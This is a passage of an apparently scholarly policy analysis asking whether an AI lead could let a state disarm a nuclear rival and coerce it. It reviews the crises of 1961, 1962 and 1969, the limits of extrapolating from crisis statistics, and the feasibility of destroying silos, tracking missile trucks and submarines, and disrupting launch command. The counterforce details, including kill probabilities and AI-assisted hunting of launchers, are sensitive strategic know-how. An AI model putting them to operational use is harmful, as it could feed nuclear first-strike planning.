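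Kaysen needed to hit 62 points in the first wave: 46 bomber bases and two aiming points at each of eight suspected missile sites. Another 26 bases, which the bombers would use as staging posts on the way to America, could wait for an hour. Of the 62 points, 21 lay close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Allowing for a loss of 25 per cent on the way, 55 aircraft would have to enter Soviet airspace unnoticed at low altitude. They would drop all their first bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen thought the raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people. The United States would then tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones.

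Kaysen claimed only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". Soviet radar might detect the bombers, some Soviet aircraft might be in the air, and missile submarines might already be at sea. He admitted that the 25 per cent loss rate was arbitrary. He also calculated that if only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a small number of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago. The full Soviet force carried an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, so a strike could destroy well over 90 per cent of it and still leave the United States with the worst disaster in its history.

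The plan was for a war that the West was already losing in Europe. Kaysen compared it with carrying out SIOP-62, under which American planners expected at least 16 million casualties in the United States. He did not suggest that the plan could win concessions in peacetime.

General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative, gave Kennedy a summary on 19 September. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes what followed. Kennedy asked whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers, advised him to strike first if nuclear war was inevitable and the key Soviet weapons had been found. Kennedy didn't comment, but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. A week later he was told that it would take 5 to 10 minutes if the missiles were fuelled and the crews on alert,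 and up to three hours if not. Kaysen's 15-minute window might therefore have been short enough on an ordinary day but too long in a crisis. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 and tacitly rejected Kaysen's idea, so Kennedy never received a smaller option.

The American Prospect (1994) claimed that the military presented Kennedy with a first-strike plan on 20 July 1961. The National Security Archive disputes this. The briefing was the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's usual exercise, in which a Soviet surprise attack killed between 48 and 71 million Americans.

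Some officials were more confident. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told Kennedy on 10 October that if nuclear use became likely, the United States should consider striking first and "could in some real sense be victorious". *America's Cold Warrior*, James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze, describes the exchange. Nitze disagreed with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in front of the president, so the government had no settled view of what a first strike would achieve.

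On 17 October, Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Four days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric made clear in a speech that the United States knew Soviet missile strength was limited. The speech came too late to have caused the retreat, but Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had. Nitze believed that American superiority had made him back down. Wilson points out that this advantage was much the same in 1958, when the crisis began, and in the summer of 1961, when Khrushchev approved the Berlin Wall. An advantage that had barely changed can't by itself explain why he gave way in October. The United States kept its access to West Berlin, but it already had that access before the crisis, and the wall stayed up.

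### Cuba, 1962

By October 1962 American strategic forces outnumbered Soviet ones by about 17 to 1. At the height of the missile crisis, the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons available. Two months earlier the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had studied two hypothetical wars set in 1965, one of which began with an American pre-emptive attack, and Kennedy attended the briefing on the study. In both wars millions of people died on each side, and the subcommittee judged that the net balance would favour the United States.

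Kennedy's advisers drew different conclusions from this advantage. Nitze and the State Department's Alexis Johnson were sure that the Soviet Union would not escalate against superior nuclear forces. Nitze said 25 years later that the other members of the president's crisis committee never consciously adopted this view. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of key committee members and finds that the Soviet ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial predictor of American choices. Kennedy began with a naval blockade, although his military advisers recommended an invasion.

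Washington also didn't know that the Soviet Union already had nuclear warheads in Cuba, even though American aircraft were photographing the island, which is about 90 miles from Florida. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, there were 158 warheads, nearly 100 of them for short-range missiles. If the United States had invaded, Soviet troops would probably have used these against the landing forces and the American base at Guantanamo. This is a reason to doubt any claim that a state can be sure of disarming a rival.

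Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles from Cuba, and Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser therefore judge that both states partly succeeded. Trachtenberg, in his article on the *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that the strategic balance mattered. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that Kennedy came to see nuclear superiority as worthless. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories tend to treat the outcome as a lucky escape rather than an American victory.

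These readings can be reconciled, since the imbalance may have made Khrushchev more willing to withdraw while Kennedy was still unwilling to attack. The evidence about Kennedy's committee is better than the evidence about Khrushchev's reasoning, so the case is more informative about what restrains a stronger state than about what makes a weaker one yield.

American confidence soon declined further. In September 1963 the subcommittee reported that, over the following years, neither side could avoid very severe damage in a full nuclear war, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate.

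### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

The only other confrontation of this kind between two nuclear powers pitted the Soviet Union against China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. By later estimates, the Soviet Union had about 10,000 warheads in 1969 and China had about 50. China had few ways to deliver its weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow.

China, the side with the small arsenal, nonetheless took the first big risk in March 1969, when its troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol. In *Roundtable 10-25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on Kroenig's 2018 book, Rachel Whitlark raises this as a problem for his theory that superiority produces resolve.

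The Soviet Union wanted China to resume talks about the border, and in August it began to hint at an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. This was close to a threat to disarm China by force. Within weeks China agreed to talks, though it conceded nothing in them. It also prepared for war, moving its leaders out of Beijing in October.

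The Soviet record is much thinner than the American one, and it is unclear what commanders told their leaders a strike would achieve. Soviet forces may have been able to destroy most of China's nuclear weapons. But even complete success would have left the Soviet Union fighting the world's most populous country along a border thousands of kilometres long, and the threat led to a meeting but won no territory. Of the cases here, this is the closest match for a state with a possible disarming capability making a demand on a nuclear-armed rival. It suggests that such a threat can frighten a government into a limited step, but it provides little evidence about whether the same government would have accepted a larger demand.

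### Tracking Soviet submarines

By the 1970s the two superpowers had roughly equal numbers of weapons, and both had missile submarines. American leaders accepted this equality reluctantly, and Francis Gavin argues in *Rethinking the Bomb* that they kept looking for an advantage in quality. They paid for more accurate missiles such as the MX and the Trident D-5, and for better intelligence and anti-submarine forces. He cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that the United States succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles.

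The American navy listened for Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed and followed them with its own submarines. This threatened the force that is supposed to be the hardest to find, because a state that can follow every enemy missile submarine could in principle sink them all at the start of a war. According to the research Gavin cites, Soviet leaders doubted that they could maintain a secure second strike indefinitely, which implies that they thought they still had one. They also had more than a thousand land-based missiles, which they could have launched on warning of an attack.

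No American president is known to have based a demand on this capability. Doing so would have revealed a closely guarded secret and helped the Soviet Union correct the weakness. The episode is therefore evidence that submarines are not always safe, but not evidence about whether such an advantage can be used to coerce an opponent. A state with an AI system that could find submarines would face the same choice between keeping the method secret and using it as a threat.

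### The 2006 claim of nuclear primacy

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's nuclear forces shrank and aged while American ones improved. Using a simple model of a nuclear exchange, Lieber and Press (2006) concluded in *The End of MAD* that these trends had brought the United States close to nuclear primacy, meaning that a first strike could conceivably destroy the long-range arsenals of both Russia and China. The University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance* reports that this would be the first time in almost 50 years that the United States had nuclear primacy, but that an American attack was unlikely.

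The claim was extreme. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on a website that follows Russian nuclear forces, notes that it covered every Russian strategic launcher, and grants only that the argument looks convincing at first. Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006) reported that Russians saw the claim as illogical, methodologically doubtful and irresponsible. Other critics thought the model addressed the wrong question, and asked whether any foreseeable dispute would be important enough to risk even a small retaliatory strike on the United States.

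A later estimate was less favourable to a first strike. Kroenig, who believes that superiority is useful, calculated in his 2018 book that a Russian retaliatory attack would destroy 12 American cities. Glaser cites the figure in the 2019 symposium and notes that it falls below the usual standard for assured destruction. A first strike that left Russia able to retaliate on that scale would still be far from disarming, and a president would have to weigh the possible loss of those cities against whatever threatening the strike might gain.

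The United States made no demand on Russia that relied on this advantage. In August 2008, two years after the article, Russia invaded Georgia, whose bid to join NATO the United States supported. Russian leaders evidently did not think American primacy, if it existed, prevented them from fighting a small war on their border. The United States made no nuclear threat, so the invasion doesn't show how Russia would have responded to one.

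### The cases that remain

| Case | How close to damage limitation or disarmament | How sure leaders were | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American monopoly, 1945–49 | Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy | Certain of no nuclear reply, less so of winning a war | Berlin blockade lasted almost a year |
| American superiority, 1950s | Some damage limitation | Expected to end a war ahead, with tens of millions dead | No preventive war; Khrushchev's first Berlin deadline |
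| Berlin, 1961 | Substantial damage limitation, with a small chance of disarmament | Divided | Khrushchev dropped his deadline; the wall stayed |
| Cuba, 1962 | Some damage limitation | Divided; Kennedy avoided an attack | Missiles withdrawn in return for American concessions |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Possibly close to disarmament | Poorly documented | China returned to talks but conceded nothing in them |
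| Submarine tracking, 1970s and 1980s | Possible damage limitation | Kept secret | No known demand |
| Lieber and Press, 2006 | Disarmament in a model | Never tested in a crisis | No known demand |

Only three of these cases can inform a forecast about coercing a nuclear-armed rival: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet threat to China in 1969. They are not fully independent, because Kennedy and Khrushchev faced each other in both Berlin and Cuba. In Berlin the stronger side was trying to keep what it had. In the other two cases it demanded a change and partly succeeded. There is no evidence in any of the three that the stronger side's leaders were confident of escaping nuclear retaliation, so there is no observed case of a state trusting its ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

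## When can a statistical result be trusted beyond its data?

No leader on record has confidently relied on an ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so any forecast of what that ability would lead to has to go beyond the data. Statisticians call this out-of-sample prediction when the new situation lies outside the range of the data behind the estimate. A related term, external validity, refers to whether a result also holds for cases the researcher didn't study. For example, a well-run drug trial on adults can still suggest the wrong dose for infants.

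Statistical software doesn't warn users when they apply a result too far beyond its data. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) gives the example of a model in which one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000, which implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. Forecasts usually come with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the data. The interval widens as the forecast moves away from the data, but the usual formula assumes that the model is right, and nobody can check that assumption far from the data.

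### Distance from the data

King and Zeng demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which the explanatory variable ranged only from 1 to 2. A straight line and a curve fitted the points almost equally well and gave similar predictions within that range, but their predictions at 5 or 6 were far apart.

Another of their examples concerns foreign aid. Suppose a researcher knows how much aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year, and after three. Estimating the aid after two disasters is interpolation, and any reasonably smooth curve through the known points will give a similar answer. Estimating the aid after four is extrapolation, and a single bend in the curve can change the answer a great deal because there are no observations beyond three disasters to constrain it.

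With several variables, it is harder to see where the data end. King and Zeng use a boundary called the convex hull. If each past case is a nail in a cork board, the hull is a rubber band stretched around all the nails. A new case outside the band requires extrapolation, even if each of its features is familiar. King and Zeng asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. Their data contained thousands of observations of autocracies, but none of those autocracies was similar enough to Canada in other respects. The same question about Poland in 1990 fell inside the hull.

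A disarmed Russia or China would resemble the autocratic Canada, because no past case combines a great power, a large arsenal and a rival able to destroy that arsenal. The Soviet Union before 1949 comes closest, but it had not yet built an arsenal. Past crises include great powers, and the data on threats include many targets without nuclear weapons, against which nuclear states succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. But many of those targets were much weaker states.

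In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), King and Zeng proved a general version of the point. Take two models that fit the data about equally well. The difference between their predictions for a new case obeys approximately this limit:

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the two predictions for the new case x, X* is the centre of the data, and L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes that the two models allow. The right-hand side is only an upper limit on how much the models disagree. It grows with distance, so they may disagree more the further the new case is from the data, but they don't have to. The proof also assumes that neither model contains a sudden jump. The limit would therefore not hold if coercion became far easier as soon as retaliation fell below some level, unless the researcher had included that break as a variable.

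King and Zeng re-examined a study of 124 civil wars, only seven of which had a large United Nations peacekeeping operation with civilian functions. The study found that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with such an operation. King and Zeng added one term to the study's model, which let the effect of an operation vary with the length of the war. The new model fitted the actual wars about as well as the old one. They then used both models to predict what would have happened if the UN had stayed out of the wars it entered and entered the others. All of these hypothetical cases lay outside the hull, and the two models' predictions were almost unrelated.

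King and Zeng emphasise that choosing a model more carefully doesn't make a result reliable far from the data, because no evidence exists there to show which model is better. A researcher needs better data, a better theory or a different question.

### How thin the crisis data are

Kroenig's result would be uncertain even for crises like those he studied. In the draft paper *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed his data and pointed out that each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the data include the Soviet defeat as a second observation, though it is the same fact. The 52 observations therefore describe 26 pairs of states in 20 crises.

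Kroenig grouped related observations to account for the links between them, but a faulty label produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting it raised the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, by about 43 per cent, and the p-value (the chance of an association at least this strong if nuclear superiority made no difference) from 0.003 to 0.039. A further correction for the small number of groups raised the p-value to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Higgins and colleagues had not yet reclassified any crisis. The corrected result is still suggestive, but much weaker than the published one.

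They then proposed seven changes to the data. For instance, France had no usable nuclear weapons during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and the CIA believed that Israel had none during the Six-Day War of 1967. Kroenig had counted the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 as a Soviet victory, but the original data set records a stalemate. Chinese troops also stayed on the disputed island. How this conflict is counted matters here because it is one of the few crises in which the stronger side may have come close to a disarming advantage.

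Historians can disagree about such judgements, so Higgins and colleagues tested how confident one would need to be in their changes to undermine the result. They simulated hundreds of data sets in which each change had a given chance of being correct. When each of the seven changes had only a 5 per cent chance, superiority was no longer significant even at a more lenient threshold of 0.10. The result was already close to that threshold, so a little doubt was enough to make it non-significant. When they considered only the changes to the Korean War and the 1969 conflict, the chance had to be about 50 per cent to have the same effect.

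Kroenig's result also depended on how he coded his variables. He measured conventional strength as a share of the two states' combined capabilities. When Higgins and colleagues instead used a simple indicator of which side was stronger, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383. Superiority was also not significant when they treated a stalemate or compromise as better than a defeat, instead of counting all three as failure.

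The result is so sensitive because the states with larger arsenals also had most of the other advantages. The side with superior conventional forces had the larger arsenal in all but two observations, from the crises over Angola and Afghanistan. The data contain no democracy with stronger conventional forces and a smaller arsenal than its opponent. Any estimate of the separate effect of nuclear superiority therefore relies on the model's extrapolation to cases that never occurred.

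Downes and Glaser's count of three successes in ten nuclear threats rests on even less data. If every threat had the same chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, would give a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 60 per cent. Another common method gives 7 to 65 per cent. For Sechser and Fuhrmann's ten successes in 49, the Wilson interval is about 11 to 34 per cent. The intervals for both counts are too narrow, because some of the threats belong to the same dispute, as the two Soviet threats to China in 1969 did.

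Even a precise success rate would be hard to apply to a stronger challenger. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) argued that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed because conventionally stronger states did no better in them than weak ones. The political scientist Phil Arena replied on the same blog that states choose how much to demand. He imagined one challenger that could expect to win 80 per cent of a disputed territory in a war and another that could expect 20 per cent. The first demands 90 per cent and the second 30 per cent, and in each case there is an even chance that the defender cares enough to refuse. Both challengers succeed half the time, but the stronger one gets three times as much territory when it succeeds.

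Arena thought this undermined Kroenig's approach as well as Sechser and Fuhrmann's. It particularly affects forecasts about an AI lead, because a state that believed it could disarm its rival would probably demand more than earlier states did. Its threats might still succeed only 20 per cent of the time while its gains grew enormously.

### What the data suggest about a secure second strike

Higgins and colleagues found one result that held up fairly well. States with an assured second strike won crises more often, and this association was significant at the 0.05 level in all but two of the versions they tried. In those two, the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10.

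Second-strike capability is more relevant to AI than the size of the arsenal. Kroenig's model controlled for it, so his estimate for superiority describes the value of extra warheads when each side's ability to retaliate stays the same. A disarming capability would remove the rival's ability to retaliate while leaving the warhead count unchanged until the strike. On the face of it, Higgins and colleagues' finding suggests that the rival would then lose more crises.

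That gives limited support to the view that a disarming advantage would be different in kind. Higgins and colleagues call the finding tentative, and for some effects the plausible range ran from almost nothing to an increase of 80 per cent or more in the chance of victory. They compare states that had an assured second strike with states that did not, rather than following a state that had one and lost it. The states without one were probably also less powerful in ways that a handful of control variables can't fully capture. The outcome they measure is victory in a crisis, which is not the same as having a demand met.

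### Two models that agree about the past

Past crises could support opposite forecasts. Suppose that history contained only three types of crisis, with many crises of each type. One researcher explains their outcomes by the ratio of warheads, and another by the number of cities the challenger expects to lose in retaliation.

| Crisis (all figures invented) | Challenger's warheads to target's | Cities the challenger expects to lose | Actual success rate | Ratio model | Damage model |
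|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 to 1 | 70 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Type B | 10 to 1 | 40 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Type C | 100 to 1 | 25 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New case | 1 to 1 | 0 | Unknown | 20% | 90% |

The ratio model puts the chance that a threat succeeds at 20 per cent when two states have equal arsenals, and adds ten points for every tenfold increase in the ratio. The damage model adds 20 to the number of cities the threatening state expects to lose, then divides 1,800 by the total to get the percentage. Both models fit the past perfectly. In the new case, AI allows one of two states with equal arsenals to find and destroy all the other's weapons. The ratio before any strike is still 1 to 1, so the ratio model still forecasts that a threat by that state would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The state's expected loss falls from 70 cities to none, so the damage model's forecast rises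 from 20 to 90 per cent.

Choosing the right variable would not be enough to settle the forecast. A third researcher could also use expected damage but fit the same three points with a curve that levels off at 45 per cent when the expected loss is below 25 cities. This researcher might reason that the other consequences of using nuclear weapons would still make the threat hard to believe. More crises of types A, B and C would not help anyone choose among the three forecasts, because in those crises the ratio and the expected damage always change together.

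### Mixing the forecasts

A forecaster who can't choose between two models can average them, giving each a weight. Suppose that a threat would succeed 20 per cent of the time if history carries over, which is roughly Sechser and Fuhrmann's rate, and 80 per cent if it doesn't. The 80 per cent is purely an assumption. If w is the probability that history carries over, the forecast is:

w × 20% + (1 − w) × 80%

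| Weight on history (w) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 74% |

The choice of weight affects the forecast more than the small amount of historical data does. At a weight of 0.5, varying the historical rate across its whole interval, from 11 to 34 per cent, moves the forecast only from about 46 to 57 per cent. Two people who agree on everything that happened in past crises can therefore still make very different forecasts if they choose different weights.

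We can't use past crises to decide how much weight to give them in predicting the effects of a military advantage gained through AI. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if the two lead us to expect different evidence. Someone who thinks the historical pattern will carry over to AI and someone who expects a break both accept that threats succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in the past. They disagree about a situation that has not occurred, so even a thousand more crises of the old kind would not change the weight.

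Crises in which retaliation would have been unusually weak could help a little. If threats had succeeded much more often as the expected damage from retaliation fell, that would be some evidence of a break in the pattern. But the crises of 1961, 1962 and 1969 are too few to show such a trend.

The weight also combines a judgement about whether an AI lead would produce a disarming capability with one about whether such a capability would change how rivals respond to threats. Someone who gave the first a 40 per cent chance and the second a 50 per cent chance would put the chance of a break at 20 per cent, and so would give history a weight of 0.8 and forecast 32 per cent. The first judgement depends mostly on engineering evidence, and the second on theories of why states give in.

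### When a mechanism carries over

A coefficient summarises how two things varied together in the data, while a mechanism is an account of why they did. Braking distances measured on dry roads are a poor guide to braking on ice, but the physics of friction is the same on both, so an engineer who measures how slippery the ice is can work out the new distance.

Kroenig's theory that a state with less to lose will run greater risks could still hold if AI made retaliation negligible, even though his coefficient for warhead superiority would be useless. Higgins and colleagues derive their second-strike result from a variation of this theory. Both versions imply that the ability to disarm a rival would embolden a state, but they differ on how complete that ability must be. Higgins and colleagues suggest that leaders may fear any sizeable attack on their cities so much that they would become bolder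 only if a first strike could destroy nearly all of the rival's arsenal.

The mechanism behind an effect tends to be a more reliable guide to its direction than to its size. Even the direction may change if another mechanism becomes more important. Fear of retaliation may have been so strong in past crises that it hid the influence of other restraints, such as the political consequences of becoming the first state since 1945 to use a nuclear weapon. If retaliation no longer mattered, those restraints could decide the outcome, and nobody has been able to measure their strength separately.

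In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng argue that tests of how far a new case lies from the data are much the better guide when a researcher is unsure of the model's form or whether it applies to that case. By implication, a researcher with a well-established theory could extrapolate more safely, as physicists can for braking distances. Theories of nuclear coercion are not that well established, since the main studies still disagree about whether nuclear superiority helps at all.

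Crises differ, which makes it harder to choose a mechanism. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow several different logics, and that this explains why results change with the choice of cases, models and codings. If so, a coefficient estimated from all crises together averages over types that work differently. It would be better to ask which type a crisis involving an AI lead would resemble, and to use the mechanism that operated in that type. There may be only a few past crises of that type, or none.

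Crises also differ in what states demand of each other. Ruiz and Preble argue that deterrence and compellence require different weapons, postures and resolve. If they are right, a mechanism that explains one may not explain the other.

### Nuclear history as an analogy

Writers on AI policy often use nuclear history more loosely, as an analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the analogy's main uses don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about strategic competition, shows what has failed before, and makes ambitious proposals easier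 to discuss.

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, can serve as a warning for AI policy. The Soviet Union rejected it, and according to one of the works Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to that work, rivals are also unlikely to see AI proposals as fair if the proposals lock in one country's lead. This warning can be useful even though uranium and software have little in common. Copying a nuclear policy directly, or applying a success rate from nuclear crises to AI, would require much closer similarity.

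The usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons matter less for a forecast about coercion, because the target still has nuclear weapons. Such a forecast extends the history of nuclear crises to a case in which one side can no longer rely on its arsenal. The problem is how far this case is from past crises, however much AI differs from nuclear technology.

Hatz repeats two cautions from the literature that apply to treating an AI lead as a new version of the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49: we can't observe what would have happened otherwise, and nuclear weapons arrived only once. Historians can't test whether the monopoly could have stopped the Soviet bomb programme if the American stockpile had been larger or the president more aggressive.

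## Could an AI lead produce an advantage that history has not seen?

Whether AI could give a state an advantage that no state had in a past crisis is mainly an engineering question. The answer depends on how much AI could help with the three ways of defeating a rival's second strike: destroying the weapons, cutting off the launch order and intercepting whatever the rival launches.

Writers who think AI could produce such an advantage assume very different levels of AI capability. Goldstein and Salib report that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation. They list developments that could end mutual vulnerability and so give one state a "strategic monopoly". These include a "transparent ocean"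 in which submarines can't hide, systems that pinpoint every mobile launcher, and missile defences that remove a rival's ability to strike back. They also allow for "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet foresee.

Pimpale assumes much less. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of his argument, he imagines the years from 2032 to 2038, when AI does almost all low-expertise office work and most programming but isn't necessarily superintelligent. He argues that such AI would make satellites, interceptors and underwater drones cheap enough to build in huge numbers, using technologies that engineers already know. Most of the technical objections concern machines of this kind. His claim is easier to check than one about weapons nobody can foresee, and more useful for forecasting.

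### Silos, trucks and submarines

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are, and they rely on reinforced construction for protection. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better accuracy was cancelling that protection. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. The chance rose because submarines could fix their own position more precisely and the missiles had better guidance.

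Accuracy also makes it practical to aim several warheads at one silo. During the Cold War, a warhead that exploded off target could destroy the next one on its way in, which strategists call fratricide. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, a review of Lieber and Press's article, that they think this problem has gone because modern warheads don't miss. Some still fail in flight, but a second warhead can make up for that. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the silo and the failures are independent, two warheads have a 99 per cent chance and three have a 99.9 per cent chance.

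Accurate warheads can also be smaller. Lieber and Press calculate that a low-yield weapon can destroy a silo while exploding high enough to avoid most of the fallout. Pimpale thinks this could cut a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken one of the restraints on ordering one.

An attacker who can destroy a rival's silos may not destroy the missiles in them, because the rival may launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. Silo-based missiles can be launched faster than any other part of an arsenal. Silos also hold only part of an arsenal. Pimpale mentions a secret American study from 1983 that found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The Soviet Union would still have had its submarines.

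Missile trucks are easy to destroy but hard to find. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described how they hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. AI might help most with finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and picking out a truck from a mass of data is the kind of task that machine learning does well. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. Even if the system couldn't find a launcher's exact location, it could help by narrowing the search area. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

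The defender's countermeasures are mostly cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Lieber and Press supported their argument with a study of how well modern sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but as Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the result doesn't carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

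Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons in peacetime, where they are fixed targets, so a surprise attack would be far easier than one during a crisis. A state that makes a demand first gives up this advantage, because the demand gives the rival good reason to scatter its trucks and send more submarines to sea. A state that wants to coerce therefore needs a stronger capability than one that only wants to attack.

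Submarines are the hardest target because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles and the sea distorts low-frequency sound, almost the only signal that travels far underwater. Winter-Levy said that nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In the optimistic account, AI would combine many weak clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for a faint wake on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites that use laser light to detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously.

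The specialists who have studied these technologies most closely doubt that they will expose missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, assessed quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening without emitting sound) would improve detection, and he calls that improvement evolutionary. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. If he is right, Pimpale's radar satellites would not find submarines however cheap they became.

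Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. First, no algorithm can extract information that noise has drowned out. A sonar operator who wants to miss fewer submarines has to accept more false alarms, and the submarines' side can add jamming and false signals at every stage of the search. Second, Russian and Chinese submarines can patrol near their own coasts, in waters known as bastions, where aircraft, mines and sensors protect them. New sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home than in a rival's waters, so Stefanick expects them to help the defender first.

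His argument about geography assumes that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors at about the same pace as China and Russia. A large AI lead would make that assumption false. The limits on signal processing and the danger of operating inside a rival's bastion don't depend on that assumption, so the lead would weaken his conclusion but not overturn it.

The Cold War record of submarine tracking gives some support to both sides. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy attributes this to noisy Soviet submarines and to geography, since the submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. He also says the American advantage was never enough for a splendid first strike. Stefanick considers American attack submarines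 the most potent threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines, but the United States had 50 of them in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

Edward Geist argues that none of these searches can achieve total awareness, because of the nature of reasoning under uncertainty, and that more computing power would not change this. In 2018 he and Andrew Lohn warned that better sensors could expose submarines and mobile missiles, as the RAND Corporation (2018) reported in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*. His 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, focuses more on what the hider can do with AI. In a review, Karadeniz (2025) describes the "fog-of-war machines" at the centre of the book, which combine AI-generated fakes, spoofed signals and radar deception.

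Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "fog of war machine", but they list it among the weapons that might undermine deterrence, since an attacker could use one to hide its intentions. That is plausible, but a defender could also plausibly use one to mislead an attacker about its arsenal. Deception helps the defender more, because the attacker has to be right about every weapon, so the defender needs to mislead it about only a few.

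### The order to launch

An attacker could try to stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command system contains more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and communication links. AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts or to target satellites. AI would help little against the deepest bunkers, about 700 metres underground. The attacker may well know where they are already, and even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon would probably not destroy them.

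Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but they say an attacker might reach the systems that carry launch orders. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but he expects AI to find software flaws that could confuse or delay them, and cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find such flaws. A few hours of confusion could help an attacker hunt for submarines and trucks.

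The attacker would still need to stay inside the rival's networks for a long time, and if the rival discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a first strike was coming. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network. It would have to test on a model of one of the most secret systems in the world, and errors in the model could make the test misleading.

Even an attack that completely cut off a country's leadership might not prevent nuclear retaliation, so the attacker would still have to deal with the weapons. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that an attack had wiped out the national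 command.

### Interception and its cost

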